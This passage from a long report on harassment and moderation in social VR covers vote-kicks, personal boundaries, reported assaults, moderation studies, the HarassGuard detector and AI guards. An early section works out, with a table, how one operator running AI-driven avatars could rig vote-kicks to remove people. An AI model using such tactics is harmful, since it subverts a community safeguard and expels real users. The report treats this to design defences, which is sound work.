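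Somebody has to report the account to protect people in other rooms. VRChat can ban an account from the whole platform, and according to VRChat Wiki, anyone who tries to get round a ban risks further penalties for all the accounts involved. This resembles LambdaMOO's 1995 rule, which suspended every character with the same owner. But it depends on people reporting, and VRChat's *Our Commitment to Enhance User Trust and Safety* (2025) acknowledged that many users don't, often because the process is confusing. The company promised to simplify it. The rank requirement may also prevent newcomers from reporting a bot that harasses them.

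### When one operator controls many voters

AI-driven avatars could also take part in the vote. Suppose 12 people are in a room and one operator brings in 8 AI-driven avatars, each with its own account of at least New User rank. The room now has 20 users, so a vote-kick needs 11 yes votes. If the operator wants to remove one of the people, the avatars supply 8 of these votes, and the operator needs 3 of the 11 other people to vote yes. Before the avatars arrived, 7 of the 11 would have had to vote yes.

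As the removals go on, the operator gradually needs fewer votes from people, because the people leave and the avatars stay:

| People in the room | Operator's avatars | Yes votes needed | Yes votes needed from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| 11 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| 9 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

After five removals, the operator can remove anybody without help. The five removals would have to happen within an hour, before the first people removed could return, and new arrivals would slow the process. But many users click yes just to clear the prompt, so finding two or three careless voters doesn't sound difficult.

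The avatars also protect each other without voting, because their presence raises the number of votes needed. To remove one of them from the original room, 11 of the 12 people have to vote yes, so two idle people are enough to prevent the removal. If Visitors count towards the total, brand-new accounts would have the same effect.

This calculation doesn't describe a known incident. Chen and colleagues warn that organised groups of people can rig votes in the same way, to protect their own members or push out opponents. Such a group needs members who are willing to turn up, while an operator with AI characters needs only accounts and computers. The operator could cast the votes by hand or with a program.

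VRChat's rules make it harder for one operator to vote with several AI avatars. According to VRChat Wiki, a user who enters a room from a second device replaces their first connection, so eight avatars require eight accounts. Each account also has to earn a rank before it can vote, which should stop bots that stand idle. But an AI character that explores worlds, holds conversations and makes friends does what the ranking system rewards. The operator might also be able to get the first promotion by buying a subscription. VRChat keeps its ranking formula secret, so outsiders can't check whether it detects automated accounts in other ways.

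### Made-up majorities

Researchers who study elections worry about the same thing on a much larger scale. UBC News' *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026) describes a paper in *Science* warning that one operator can now run thousands of AI personas that appear to agree independently. A majority is informative partly because its members decide independently. An essay about the paper, quoted by The Debrief, argues that this independence is lost when one operator controls many personas. In VRChat, the personas wouldn't have to persuade anyone, because their votes would remove the target.

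In *Avatarobots and the crisis of democracy*, Voinea, Vică, Uszkai and Dancu (2026) apply the worry to virtual worlds. They define avatarobots as digital agents that resemble people, usually in speech and behaviour, and operate at least partly without continuous human control. They argue that such agents can fabricate "synthetic majorities" and simulate political agency, which distorts the signals that make democratic decisions legitimate. Under their proposed Principle of Accountable Free Expression, somebody must be responsible for what an agent says (authenticity), discussion must be protected from people who would use their wealth to control it (non-domination), and others must be able to check where a political message came from (verifiability).

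These criteria concern political speech, so applying them to vote-kicks is an extension, but they fit fairly well. People in a room should be able to tell whether a vote comes from a person who is accountable for it, and nobody should be able to buy eight votes by paying for eight accounts. VRChat currently meets neither standard, because voters see only a prompt and the number of accounts matters more than the number of people behind them. Verifiability is the hardest criterion to meet, since users have good reasons to stay anonymous, and harassed people in particular might not want their votes to be public.

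Most of the fixes that Chen and colleagues propose were designed for human voters and would do little against AI avatars. An operator can move the avatars close to the target, and a language model can write a plausible explanation. Extra weight for accounts with a good history would delay an operator but not stop a patient one. The "I don't know" option could make things worse. In the room of 20, if the target and two friends vote no, the other nine people choose "I don't know" and the eight avatars vote yes, the vote fails under the present rule because it needs 11 yes votes. If the nine people drop out of the count, the avatars win by eight to three.

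Looking for patterns is more promising. The Max Planck Society's *AI "swarms" could quietly threaten democracy* recommends detecting statistically unlikely agreement. In VRChat, this could mean flagging accounts that repeatedly enter rooms together and always vote the same way. Groups of friends do this too, so a flag should lead to a review, not an automatic penalty.

The simplest rule would be that AI-driven avatars neither vote nor count towards the total. In the example, the room would again have 12 voters and need 7 votes. VRChat would need to know which accounts are AI-driven, a question related to its 2026 survey on AI labels. If it relied on operators to declare their characters, it would miss those run by someone who wants to rig a vote.

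Another approach is to check that each voter is a different person, without asking who they are. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy (2020)* argues for this in online democracy generally, on the grounds that every real person should have exactly one vote and that identifying people by their attributes threatens their privacy. VRChat already has rooms that admit only users who have verified their age. These should make it harder for one person to bring eight accounts, though age verification isn't a test of personhood. Somebody could still verify an account and then hand it to an AI, but that would be much less harmful, because the AI would take over its owner's one vote instead of adding seven more.

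Until such checks exist, people facing a room full of hostile avatars can open another room, as Deantwo advises when toxic players are in the majority. If the new room is public, the operator can follow them there. If a group hosts it, a moderator can remove all eight accounts without a vote and ban them from the group's later rooms. A group-hosted room is probably the best defence users have now, but it takes the decision to remove someone away from the people in the room. One user complained in *Revise Group Moderation Rights in Public Instances* that the power to expel people had passed from the majority to anyone a group had made a moderator.

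## QuiVr and Horizon Worlds: keeping avatars at a distance

A vote-kick removes someone who has already misbehaved. Some VR developers have tried to act earlier by stopping avatars from getting close enough to touch each other.

### A groping report in an archery game

In October 2016 a woman using the pseudonym Jordan Belamire published an essay about QuiVr, a VR archery game in which she had shot zombies alongside strangers. All the avatars looked alike, and she wrote that only her voice showed she was a woman (quoted in Quartz's *Virtual Reality is a hotbed for sexual assault*). A player called BigBro442 made groping gestures at her avatar and chased her. She moved away and told him to stop, but he continued until she quit the game. A man had once groped her in a Starbucks, and she found the shock and disgust in QuiVr "not too far off from that", according to WTKR's *She's been sexually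 assaulted 3 times* (2016).

QuiVr already had a setting called the Personal Bubble, which made other players' hands vanish when they came near the user's face. Its developers, Jackson and Schenker, admitted in *Dealing With Harassment in VR* that they had only thought of players blocking someone's view. After reading the essay, Schenker spent the morning extending the bubble to the whole body.

The two developers then decided this wasn't enough, because it dealt with the groping but not with the harm that groping does to the player. Until then, players had to pause the game and search a menu to turn the bubble on. The developers added a faster and more dramatic way, which they called a power gesture. The user puts their hands together, pulls both triggers and draws their hands apart. The user and nearby players then disappear from each other's view, and the game mutes the others until the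 user chooses whom to hear again. These effects mostly occur in each player's own view, so nobody can use the gesture to spoil the game for everyone else.

Jackson and Schenker wanted the target to regain control before the encounter ended. They argued that taking off the headset doesn't achieve that, because the threat is still there when the player puts it back on. They weren't sure their solution would work, but they offered their code to other developers and hoped that a single gesture might become the VR equivalent of dialling 911. No gesture has become standard in that way. *Facing the Illusion and Reality of Safety in Social VR* describes a "talk to the hand" gesture in Rec Room that opens a menu of safety tools, but S.B., Sabir and Das (2024), in *Enabling Developers, Protecting Users*, found that safety controls still varied widely between apps.

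### Horizon Worlds and Horizon Venues

Five years after the QuiVr essay, a woman testing Meta's Horizon Worlds before its public release reported that a stranger had groped her avatar. Donestech's *The metaverse has a groping problem already* dates her report to 26 November 2021. Meta's internal review concluded that she should have used Safe Zone, a bubble that users can activate when they feel threatened. Nobody can touch, talk to or interact with them until they lift it.

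The woman's own account, which the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, republished in full, is less favourable to Meta. She had been in the plaza for less than a minute and hadn't spoken. Other people there supported the man who groped her. She reported him and eventually blocked him, while a guide, an experienced user whom Meta had trained to help, moved to the far side of the map. She may not have used Safe Zone, but her post contradicts Meta's claim, repeated in PC Gamer's *Meta's solution to VR creepers*, that she hadn't used the blocking feature.

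The Cato Institute concluded that blocking had worked and the guide had failed. This seems only partly right, because although blocking may have ended the harassment, the man had already groped the woman's avatar and the crowd had taken his side. She asked Meta for a personal bubble that would force people away from her.

A month later Nina Jane Patel, a psychotherapist who researches virtual worlds, posted an account of an assault in Horizon Venues, Meta's app for live events. *Woman speaks out after being 'gang raped' in Facebook's metaverse* (Fabiani, 2022) dates the post to 21 December 2021. Patel wrote that within 60 seconds of joining, three or four avatars with male voices harassed her, sexually assaulted her avatar and took photos. In a later account, Orato's *Tech expert bravely speaks out after enduring sexual abuse in the metaverse* (2024), she recalled practising with the controls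 before she entered the lobby, where the men surrounded her within seconds. So practising beforehand didn't help, and any tool that took a minute to find would have been too slow.

### How Meta's Personal Boundary works

Meta introduced Personal Boundary on 4 February 2022. It surrounds each avatar with an invisible zone two feet in radius, according to Engadget's *Meta adds 'personal boundaries' to Horizon Worlds and Venues to fight harassment*, so two avatars stay about four feet (1.2 metres) apart. When someone walks towards another avatar, the system stops them at the limit, with no visible barrier or vibration. If they reach into the other person's space, their avatar's hands vanish, as they did before the new feature.

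The avatars can still move past one another. If the bubbles were solid, they would create a new form of abuse. When the tester asked for a bubble, the Cato Institute warned that people could use one to block doorways or trap someone in a corner.

At first, users could not turn the boundary off. Vivek Sharma, the Meta vice president in charge of Horizon, wrote in the launch announcement, *Introducing a Personal Boundary for Horizon Worlds and Venues* (2022), that an always-on boundary would help to "set behavioral norms" in a new medium. But it also meant that friends had to stretch out their arms to exchange a high five.

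On 15 March 2022 Meta relaxed the rule in Horizon Worlds after users complained about such restrictions. Meta wanted to make high fives, fist bumps and selfies easier. Users could now apply the boundary to everyone, to nobody, or only to people they didn't follow back, which was the default. When two people had different settings, the stricter one applied, so a person who had turned the boundary off still couldn't approach someone who wanted it on. In Horizon Venues the boundary stayed on for everyone by default.

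On 13 December 2023, Meta again made changes in response to users. Avatars that entered someone's space now faded faster, which Meta said would increase people's feeling of comfort and control. Meta also adjusted the physical barrier to make high fives easier, while still keeping avatars a few feet apart.

The boundary didn't end reports of assault. In May 2022, the campaign group SumOfUs reported an assault on the avatar of one of its researchers in Horizon Worlds (Arab News, *Woman claims her avatar was sexually assaulted in the metaverse*, 2022). By then users could turn the boundary off, so the report alone doesn't show that the boundary failed.

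News reports conflict over what happened to Horizon Worlds in VR in 2026, mainly because Meta changed its mind within days. Engadget's *Meta will shut down VR Horizon Worlds access in June* (2026) reported that headset users would lose all access after 15 June, leaving only the phone version. Sutrich (2026), in *Horizon Worlds is officially dead on VR*, added a correction from Meta's chief technology officer, who said that existing worlds would stay playable in VR while new ones would be for phones only. Luna (2026), in *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR*, reports instead that after the partial reversal, only worlds built with the newer Horizon Engine would lose VR. In both later accounts some worlds would stay in VR, but Meta has clearly moved its effort to phones.

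Distance still matters to people on a flat screen. Xie, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Personal Space in Social Virtual Worlds*, showed 195 people in Germany a two-minute video, filmed from the user's viewpoint in the game platform Roblox, in which a stranger at a virtual concert keeps following the user. Each participant saw one of three versions:

- The user has no safety feature and finally has to log out.
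- A bubble hides the stranger whenever he comes close, unless the user gives him permission.
- The user blocks the stranger, and both disappear from each other's view.

Participants rated the bubble and blocking better than no feature for trust, control, satisfaction and willingness to use the world. Only the bubble improved their sense of safety. They rated how reliably they could have prevented unwanted closeness at 3.92 out of 5 with the bubble, 3.17 with blocking and 3.09 with no feature. The difference is plausible because blocking starts only after the stranger has come close. But participants were judging a mild scene in a video, and none of them had to find the right button while a stranger was pestering them.

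### Why blocking fails in a crowded room

S.B. and colleagues interviewed 18 people in the United States who had experienced harassment in VR, mostly in games. The interviews covered 35 combinations of participant and app. In 23 of these, the participant knew of at least one safety control at the time, and in 19 they used one. Muting was the most common choice, followed by blocking.

Muting worked well against insults, and blocking worked when there were only a few harassers. Blocking was much harder in a crowd, where a user had to find the offender's name in a long list, often full of special characters, or point at an avatar that kept moving. One participant found it faster to leave VRChat than to block every offender separately. In a virtual cinema, the microphone symbol showed who was shouting, but people could not identify someone who hid silently under the seats and slapped their hands.

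Blocking had serious limits even when it worked. One woman explained that if she blocked a man making sexual gestures at her avatar, everyone else could still see the gestures. The harasser might not learn that anyone objected, and he could return with a new account. In team games, muting a teammate also cut off useful information. Another participant used quick travel, which moves a user to another place in the same app. It worked because the harassers couldn't tell where she had gone, but she felt punished by having to abandon what she was doing.

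The study can't show how often each tool fails, because the researchers chose a small group of people who had experienced harassment. They also reasonably excluded anyone diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder, so they probably missed some of the worst cases. Still, the practical problems are specific and believable, and the developers they interviewed conceded that safety tools put much of the responsibility on the user. One developer said it was hard to test whether a tool works under stress, because testers can't easily recreate the experience.

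### Tools that act sooner

In *Building Proactive and Instant-Reactive Safety Designs to Address Harassment*, Liao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to fix some of these problems with designs that prevent harassment (proactive) or stop it as it happens (instant-reactive). After interviewing eight gamers, they built a prototype called Puffer and tested it with 16 people in pairs.

Puffer's bubble can stop another avatar, as Meta's does, or make both people invisible to each other. If the bubble is off, Puffer can warn the user that a stranger is approaching, show the direction with an arrow and let the user turn the bubble on with one button. Users can wear badges with their preferences, such as "No Physical Interaction". That badge automatically turns on the bubble, which flashes visibly if someone ignores the badge. A bystander can privately suggest a safety tool to somebody, who can accept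 it with one click. Puffer temporarily stops people who send too many suggestions from sending more.

To test the tools without harassing anyone, researchers chased participants in a game of tag. More participants raised the bubble in time with the warning's button than through the menu, and without the warning they didn't notice a tagger coming from behind. The participants also watched two researchers act out an unwanted interaction. Six of the eight who saw it with badges recognised it as harassment, compared with three of the eight who saw it without them. That result is encouraging, but with such small groups it could easily be chance.

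Some participants said pop-up warnings could overwhelm a person under stress, or appear so often in a crowded room that people would turn them off. Some women worried that a badge asking for solitude would attract harassers. Others didn't want solid bubbles because friendly touches, such as patting someone's head in VRChat, are part of the fun. Most participants were college-age and all of them tested Puffer in front of researchers, so it's unclear how the tools would work in a public room full of strangers.

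### Who has to do the work

Many of these tools require the target to protect themselves. Monash Lens' *Sexual assault in the metaverse is part of a bigger problem* (2022) criticised Meta's recommendation of Safe Zone because technical solutions alone are insufficient and sometimes problematic. Women in LambdaMOO had made a similar complaint in 1993, when others told them to type @gag. The criticism is strongest when a company explains an incident by the target's failure to press a button, as Meta did with its tester.

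Meta's best reply is that a default works without any action by the target. Personal Boundary was already on when a newcomer arrived, so it would have protected someone like Patel in her first minute. It also signals to everyone that keeping one's distance is normal and that coming closer requires agreement. The Cato Institute's argument that users shouldn't have to wait for moderators supports this reply, although Cato preferred tools that users activate themselves.

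The claim about norms is weaker than the claim about protection. Sharma offered no evidence that people behaved better because of the boundary, and someone whose avatar stops might think the software is faulty. Liao and colleagues mention new players who made this mistake when a bubble was on by default. A visible signal, like Puffer's flashing bubble, would at least make the rule clear. A default also can't replace punishment, since a man who repeatedly runs into someone's boundary is still harassing her. Platforms should enforce distance by default and still hold people responsible for trying to get round it.

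### Checking an AI character's steps

Distance rules work better for AI characters than for people. A platform can refuse to move a person's avatar forward when they push a thumbstick, but if they take a real step or stretch out an arm, it can only change what others see. An AI character has no body outside the program, so other code can check every step and gesture its software requests before the character moves.

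Ordinary code should do that check, rather than the language model. An operator could tell the model to keep 1.2 metres from people, but the designers of ELLMA-T, the English tutor in VRChat, found that GPT-4 didn't reliably follow even the order of a lesson. Code can compare the character's next position with everybody else's and reject it if it's too close, whatever the model has written. The platform should run this code, because a malicious operator could delete it. For characters that belong to a world, such as those in Horizon Worlds, the platform could build the check into the tools that creators use.

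Suppose an AI character is 5 metres from a person who is standing still, and walks straight towards them at 1.4 metres a second, a normal walking pace. If the minimum distance is 1.2 metres, the character can walk 5 − 1.2 = 3.8 metres before the code rejects its next step. This takes 3.8 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 2.7 seconds. If the code checks positions ten times a second, the character moves 14 centimetres between checks. The code therefore has to test the character's next position, or the character could end up as much as 14 centimetres too close.

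The same example shows why a spoken refusal isn't enough. Suppose the person takes one second to notice the character and say "stop". ELLMA-T waits for two seconds of silence before it treats a turn as finished, so a character built the same way would start transcribing the word after about three seconds. Without a distance limit, it would have walked 4.2 metres by then and would be 80 centimetres away, still moving while the software processed the word.

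People will also walk up to AI characters, sometimes to harass them. If a character backs away automatically, a prankster could herd it into a bystander. It would be safer for the character to stand still and fade from the view of anyone who comes too close.

### A follower that never gets bored

A distance limit doesn't prevent following. A character could stay 1.3 metres behind someone for as long as they remained in the room, even as they walked away, without breaking a 1.2-metre rule. According to PC Gamer, the columnist Parmy Olson described how she and another woman had to block a man who followed them around Horizon Worlds making inappropriate remarks. A program could follow someone for longer than a person would, because it doesn't get bored or need to eat.

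A fairly simple rule could require a character to stop following a person, and wait until they call it, if it has stayed within 3 metres of them while they moved more than 10 metres without speaking to it. These distances are illustrative, and a platform would have to adjust them by watching how people use its worlds. The rule should also cover characters that teleport after the person. If the person leaves for another room, the operator's program shouldn't be able to look up where they went.

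Cornering needs a separate rule because several characters can surround someone while each keeps the required distance. If the 1.2-metre limit also applies between the characters, six of them fit evenly in a circle 1.2 metres from a person. An operator that turns off the limit between its own characters, as two Horizon users can by following each other, can fit in more. Eight would stand about 90 centimetres apart and block most of the person's view. The person could push past them under Meta's rule, but being surrounded would still be frightening. A platform could let only one character from each operator come within, say, 4 metres of a person unless the person invites more. It should also forbid characters from standing between a person and the only exit.

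The limit also doesn't prevent repeated approaches. The character in the example could walk up to the limit in 2.7 seconds, walk back in another 2.7 and start again, making eleven permitted approaches a minute. After a person has moved away or refused contact, the character should have to keep a larger distance for the rest of the visit. The restriction should apply to all of the operator's characters so that another one can't approach in its place.

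Such rules would be too strict for people, because people follow their friends around and come back to apologise. An AI character that is restricted by mistake usually just has to wait for someone to call it over. As with votes, though, the platform would first need to know which avatars are AI-driven.

### Recording consent and its withdrawal

Some people will want an AI character to come closer. A language learner might ask a tutor to walk beside her through a virtual supermarket, and players of a horror game expect monsters to chase them. So the rules need exceptions, and the software needs a reliable way to detect when one applies.

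The platform could keep a short record of each permission, listing the person's account, the operator's account, what the person has allowed (such as a closer distance, following or touch), the room, and when the permission ends. The movement check would read this record before allowing a step that the ordinary rules forbid, and would refuse the step if there were no record. Permission to follow wouldn't include permission to touch, and any permission would lapse when the person or the avatar left the room.

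Refusals shouldn't be stored in the character's own memory. Celeste AI, for example, clears its memory on command for any visitor, so if it stored refusals there, one visitor could erase another's. The platform could store them instead, because it can already tell accounts apart.

In the video that Xie and colleagues used, the user accepts the stranger's request to come close and later revokes it, which makes him disappear again. To revoke it, the user has to confirm in a pop-up window. Confirmation makes sense for giving permission, but withdrawing it should take one button press or a simple gesture like QuiVr's and work immediately. When two participants' settings differ, Meta applies the stricter one, which is the right result because both have to agree to closeness and either can end it.

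An AI character could also wear people down by repeatedly asking for permission. Puffer's limit on repeated suggestions is a useful model. One request per visit would probably be enough, and people should be able to refuse all requests in advance. To protect privacy, the platform could tell the operator's program only whether a particular movement is allowed, and keep the record only briefly, in case of complaints. A public list of refusals would recreate the problem that the women who tested Puffer feared from badges.

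Withdrawing permission can also do more against an AI character than blocking does against a person, because it can take effect for everyone in the room. If a woman withdraws an AI character's permission, the platform can reject its next gesture towards her before anyone sees it. The platform could also refuse to play anything the character says while facing her, although it would be much harder to catch the character talking about her to others.

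## Moderators, automated detection and AI guards in social VR

Distance rules control where avatars can go, but somebody still has to judge what people say and do there. On older social media, a moderator or a program can read a post hours later, exactly as its target did. Speech and gestures in social VR usually leave nothing to examine afterwards.

### What a moderator can see and hear

For *Challenges of Moderating Social Virtual Reality* (2023), Sabri, Chen and colleagues attended 100 public events in AltspaceVR, Horizon Worlds and Rec Room in the summer of 2022. They saw potentially harmful behaviour at 45 of them. No moderator was present at 22 of those 45, and at another 9 a moderator was present but did nothing.

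Moderators dealt with 24% of the incidents, mostly the ones that disturbed everybody. They acted on 6 of 17 cases of disruptive noise and 5 of 9 cases of disruptive movement, but on only 1 of 10 cases of harassing language and none of the 9 cases of simulated physical violence. The researchers picked well-attended events, so the figures may not hold for smaller ones.

The team also interviewed 11 volunteer moderators from AltspaceVR, a Microsoft platform that has since closed. Most VR worlds use spatial audio, so people hear only those near them. A moderator on a raised platform could see the whole room but not hear it. So moderators watched for the bubble that appeared when someone spoke, studied the body language of people nearby, and then teleported over to listen or asked a friend in the audience. They preferred open rooms with no walls to hide behind. In unfurnished rooms visitors lined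 up along the walls, and one moderator found that chairs spread them out. Others patrolled, though they knew a harasser could wait until they moved on.

Moderators who saw an incident could not always tell what it meant. One moderator said that you have to know whether two people are friends, because friends use language that would be unacceptable between strangers. A host said a platform administrator had removed someone for trolling when the host and that person had planned the stunt as part of the show. And since nothing is stored, moderators may have to take an accuser's word. In Rec Room, the researchers watched a moderator remove a user for transphobia without asking what the user had said. The accusation may well have been true, but nobody could have checked it on appeal.

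Some of the moderators' complaints were about slow tools. AltspaceVR made them choose a reason before removing someone, and the offender carried on while the moderators read the options. They wanted to put the offender in a holding area first and fill in the form afterwards. One moderator also wanted to be able to click on a distant avatar and hear what it was saying.

### How VRChat and Horizon Worlds moderate

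In *Trust and Safety in Social XR*, Redeker, Pfannenschmidt and colleagues (2026) compared the written policies of VRChat and Horizon Worlds, and used company documents and news reports to piece together how the two companies enforce them. They call VRChat's approach "anticipatory and personalized" and Horizon's "reactive and standardized".

VRChat users decide in advance what to see and hear from strangers, partly through the trust ranks. Creators must label sexual or violent content so that others can filter it out. To report somebody effectively, a user has to fill in a form on the website and ideally attach their own recording. VRChat tells the user when it has processed the case but not what happened to the accused.

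Horizon Worlds partly solves the problem that nothing is stored by keeping a rolling recording of the last two minutes on the user's headset. If the user files a report, Meta's moderators receive the recording, which Meta may store for up to two years and use to train detection models. Meta's safety specialists also used to watch trouble spots live, invisible to the people there, but in June 2024 Meta limited them to reviewing reports. Mute-assist automatically silences people who shout or use offensive words.

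Redeker and colleagues suggest that VRChat's approach may produce a community that regulates itself better. The evidence for this is thin, because neither company publishes moderation figures and the press mostly covers failures. Both systems have failed in public. A comic artist blocked a man who was harassing her in VRChat, and he began joining her friends' conversations. She couldn't see him, so her friends appeared to be talking to themselves. In Horizon Worlds, BuzzFeed journalists filled a private world with misinformation slogans of a kind Meta bans on Facebook. They reported it three times, and a trained specialist decided that it broke no rules. Meta removed it after the journalists contacted its press office.

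Social VR rules mostly come from social media. In *Homogenising harm across realities*, Kyooeun Jang and Ananny (2026) compared the guidelines of Horizon Worlds, VRChat, Roblox and the avatar app Zepeto with Meta's standards for its older services. They found remarkably similar definitions and categories of harm, including echoes of early social media guidelines, alongside some newer provisions for harm done through avatars. One advantage of borrowing rules is that people already know them. But rules that judge individual messages could miss an AI character that follows somebody from room to room while sending only friendly messages.

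### How HarassGuard looks for harassment

Automated detection might help with the shortage of moderators. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *HarassGuard*, built a system that looks for physical harassment in video of avatars. It relies on a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and replies in text. It works like this:

1. The system cuts the video into ten-second clips and takes six still frames from each.
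2. It adds written instructions that define harassment and harmless play, list what to look for (striking, following, blocking someone's way) and tell the model to answer "benign" if it is uncertain.
3. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the team had trained further on 200 of its own clips, labels the clip as harassment or benign and gives a short reason.
4. A second set of instructions asks the model to choose between aggression, violation of personal space, disruption and benign behaviour.

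The researchers staged the footage because nobody had collected any. Fourteen volunteers took turns as attacker and victim in a small virtual world with a conversation room, a climbing wall, a slingshot range and a game of hitting pigs with a hammer. Attackers punched, slapped, followed or blocked their victims, or moved their faces close to them. Everyone used the same free banana-man avatar. After discarding unusable recordings, the team had 3,408 clips, 76% of which showed harassment.

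HarassGuard classified 88.09% of the clips correctly when distinguishing harassment from harmless behaviour, only about 12 points above the 76% that a program would score by always answering "harassment". It classified 68.85% correctly when choosing between the four categories. A more conventional video model did about as well (88.04% and 70.57%), but it needed 1,115 training clips.

HarassGuard has several limits that matter more than its score. The team dropped every clip with more than two people because the models confused the avatars, so the system is untested on the kind of group attack that Nina Jane Patel described in Horizon Venues. A ten-second clip also can't show that someone has been following a person for half an hour. Analyzing the clip takes another 5.5 seconds, so a moderator might get the alarm about 15 seconds after the harassment began. Accuracy also depends heavily on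 the wording of the instructions. Before the extra training, it was 67% with the simplest instructions and 82% with the best ones, but it fell to 32% when the researchers added examples.

According to Lee and colleagues, an earlier system from 2024, HardenVR, recognised pinching, punching and slapping with over 98% accuracy from the positions of avatars and hands and the buttons people pressed, but did much worse without the button data. They object that such movement data can identify the person wearing the headset. HarassGuard avoids this by using only video, but it assumes that the platform films all its users, which many people might find no less intrusive. It also doesn't analyse sound. In 2024 another group built an agent that uses a language model to detect hate speech in VR voice chat as people talk, and a complete system would need both kinds of detector.

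### How many alarms would be false

Most of what people do in VR is harmless, but most of HarassGuard's clips showed harassment. Its separate error rates on harassing and harmless clips therefore matter more than its overall accuracy. Lee and colleagues don't report those rates, but readers can calculate them from two figures the team publishes.

Let h be the share of harassment clips the system flags, and b the share of harmless clips it correctly leaves alone. The published recall, 0.8260, is the plain average of the two, so h + b = 1.652. Accuracy is their average weighted by how common each kind of clip is, so 0.7606h + 0.2394b = 0.8809. These equations give h ≈ 0.93 and b ≈ 0.72. This assumes that the test clips had the same mix as the whole dataset, which seems right because h and b also reproduce the published precision of 0.84.

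HarassGuard thus catches about 93% of harassment but also flags about 28% of harmless clips, even though its instructions tell it to give people the benefit of the doubt. If 1% of 1,000 interactions are harassment, the result is:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 277 | 713 | 990 |
| Total | 286 | 714 | 1,000 |

About 3% of the alarms would be correct. Two friends playing for an hour would produce 360 clips and around 100 false alarms. For even half of the alarms to be correct, the system would have to flag fewer than 1% of harmless clips instead of 28%. GPT-4o is an old model and a current one would probably do better, but the gap is very large.

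Waiting until the system has flagged three clips in a row would reduce false alarms. If its errors were independent, this would leave about 22 false alarms and 8 correct ones. The errors probably aren't independent, because someone hitting a pig with a hammer looks much the same in every clip. The system could also miss any attack shorter than half a minute.

HarassGuard would be more useful if it ran only where harassment is common. Road to VR's *Tackling the Unique Challenges of Moderating Social VR at Scale* recommends concentrating on the riskiest places and sampling what happens there. If 20% of the interactions in a high-risk room are harassment, HarassGuard would produce 186 correct alarms and 223 false ones per 1,000 interactions, which a human reviewer could reasonably work through. According to the article, sampling misses incidents as they happen, and its strength is deterrence.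 A detector with these error rates should not punish people on its own.

### AI guards

Some researchers want to give the moderating program its own avatar. *Big Buddy* (Fiani, Bretin and colleagues, 2023), a University of Glasgow study, tested the idea with 43 children aged 8 to 16. Each child built block towers in a virtual classroom against fictitious competitors, whom the children were told were real players. The competitors knocked the child's tower down. In one round nobody intervened. In the others, a large robot called Big Buddy announced a punishment. It reset the offender's points to zero, reset the points and said it had notified the offender's parents, or did both and removed the offender from the game.

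Compared with when Big Buddy was absent, children felt less sad when he imposed all three punishments and safer when he only reset the points. Their anger was about the same in each case. They rated the full set of punishments fairer than the reset alone, though some thought it too harsh and two suggested a warning first. One child felt better without Big Buddy, because "all I felt was him staring at me". Of the 17 parents interviewed, 8 said they would rather have him there than no supervision, but they wanted to stay involved themselves.

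These results show that children like a guard that is always right. The researchers scripted both the sabotage and the response, so Big Buddy never punished an innocent child and never missed a guilty one. A guard that relied on HarassGuard would often punish innocent children. Children who had seen it throw out a friend for swinging a hammer might feel less safe with it around.

Fiani's doctoral thesis, *Safeguarding children from harassment in social VR* (2026), continued the work with further studies involving children, parents, grandparents and experts, though Big Buddy remained a simulation. She argues that existing safety tools put the responsibility on the child. Her proposed guard would help before, during and after an incident, and would leave children and parents some control over it.

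*Social VR Administrator* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the HarassGuard team presented at a workshop in March, proposes an agent that first considers the setting and how the people know each other, to work out which norms apply. The design also switches between detection models, partly to keep costs down. Context is the right problem to work on, since a hammer blow is normal in one room and an assault in another. But the agent would need to know who is friends with whom, and a harasser may well be on his target's friends list.

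Adult users had mixed and mostly hypothetical opinions of AI moderators. For *Towards Leveraging AI-based Moderation to Address Emergent Harassment in Social Virtual Reality*, Schulenberg, Li and colleagues (2023) interviewed 39 social VR users in spring 2022, when no major platform used AI moderators. Many hoped an AI would apply the same standard to everybody, never take a break and never take sides. Several black women among them trusted it more than a human moderator, who might gossip or use private conversations against them. One interviewee compared it to cameras in a shop, which deter thieves who think they can get away from the staff.

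They also worried that the AI would block friends who insult each other for fun, misunderstand accents, or fail to see that people in a horror world are supposed to frighten you. Some pointed out that an AI could inherit its developers' biases, for instance if the developers didn't believe anyone could be harassed in VR. One volunteer moderator predicted that VRChat would die instantly if it announced it was recording voices for an AI, and said VRChat should publish the code.

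The hope for consistency now looks too optimistic, because HarassGuard's accuracy depended so much on the wording of its instructions. Consistent software can also repeat the same mistake in every room. The interviewees' preferred arrangement holds up better. Users would report problems, software would spot patterns in the reports, and people would decide the difficult cases. One interviewee suggested that the software should ignore a single block against a user but remove the user after 20, with a human hearing the appeal. An organised group could abuse this, as it can abuse a vote-kick, so the appeal is essential.

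### Checking an AI character before it speaks

Redeker and colleagues note that platforms can't screen live conversation in advance, because people's words reach listeners as they say them. But the speech and movements of an AI character like ELLMA-T start as text and commands, which a filter could check before anyone hears or sees the result. The added delay would hardly matter, because the character already pauses before it responds.

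Blocking a harmless sentence also does much less harm when the speaker is an AI character rather than a person. The character can produce another sentence, but a person whose joke is blocked loses their say and will resent it. A platform can therefore filter characters far more strictly than it could decently filter people, and tolerate many more false alarms.

The same feature makes it possible to keep a proper record, which Sabri's moderators did not have. For each line, the log could contain the time and room, the program's transcription of what it heard, the operator's instructions, the sentence or gesture the model generated, and whether the filter allowed it. A moderator could then tell whether the operator had instructed the character to insult people, a visitor had provoked it, or the program had wrongly transcribed an innocent remark.

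Human moderators could also follow the log live. The AltspaceVR volunteer who wanted to listen to distant avatars could instead read what every AI character in the room was saying, without eavesdropping on the people. Visitors' words, which the log also contains, are more sensitive. A platform could keep the character's lines for several weeks but, much as Meta's headsets do, delete what visitors said after a few minutes unless somebody files a report. Evidence that a visitor had provoked a character would then sometimes disappear before anybody complained.

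Whoever runs an AI character's program controls its text and log. If the platform provides the language model, as it could in worlds built with its own tools, it can check the text itself. If the operator runs the character on their own computer and signs in through a user account, the platform receives only sound and movement. To check the text, it would have to require operators to send each line to its filter before the character speaks, then compare a sample of the recorded speech with the submitted text to catch operators who cheat.

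### Volume and shared blind spots

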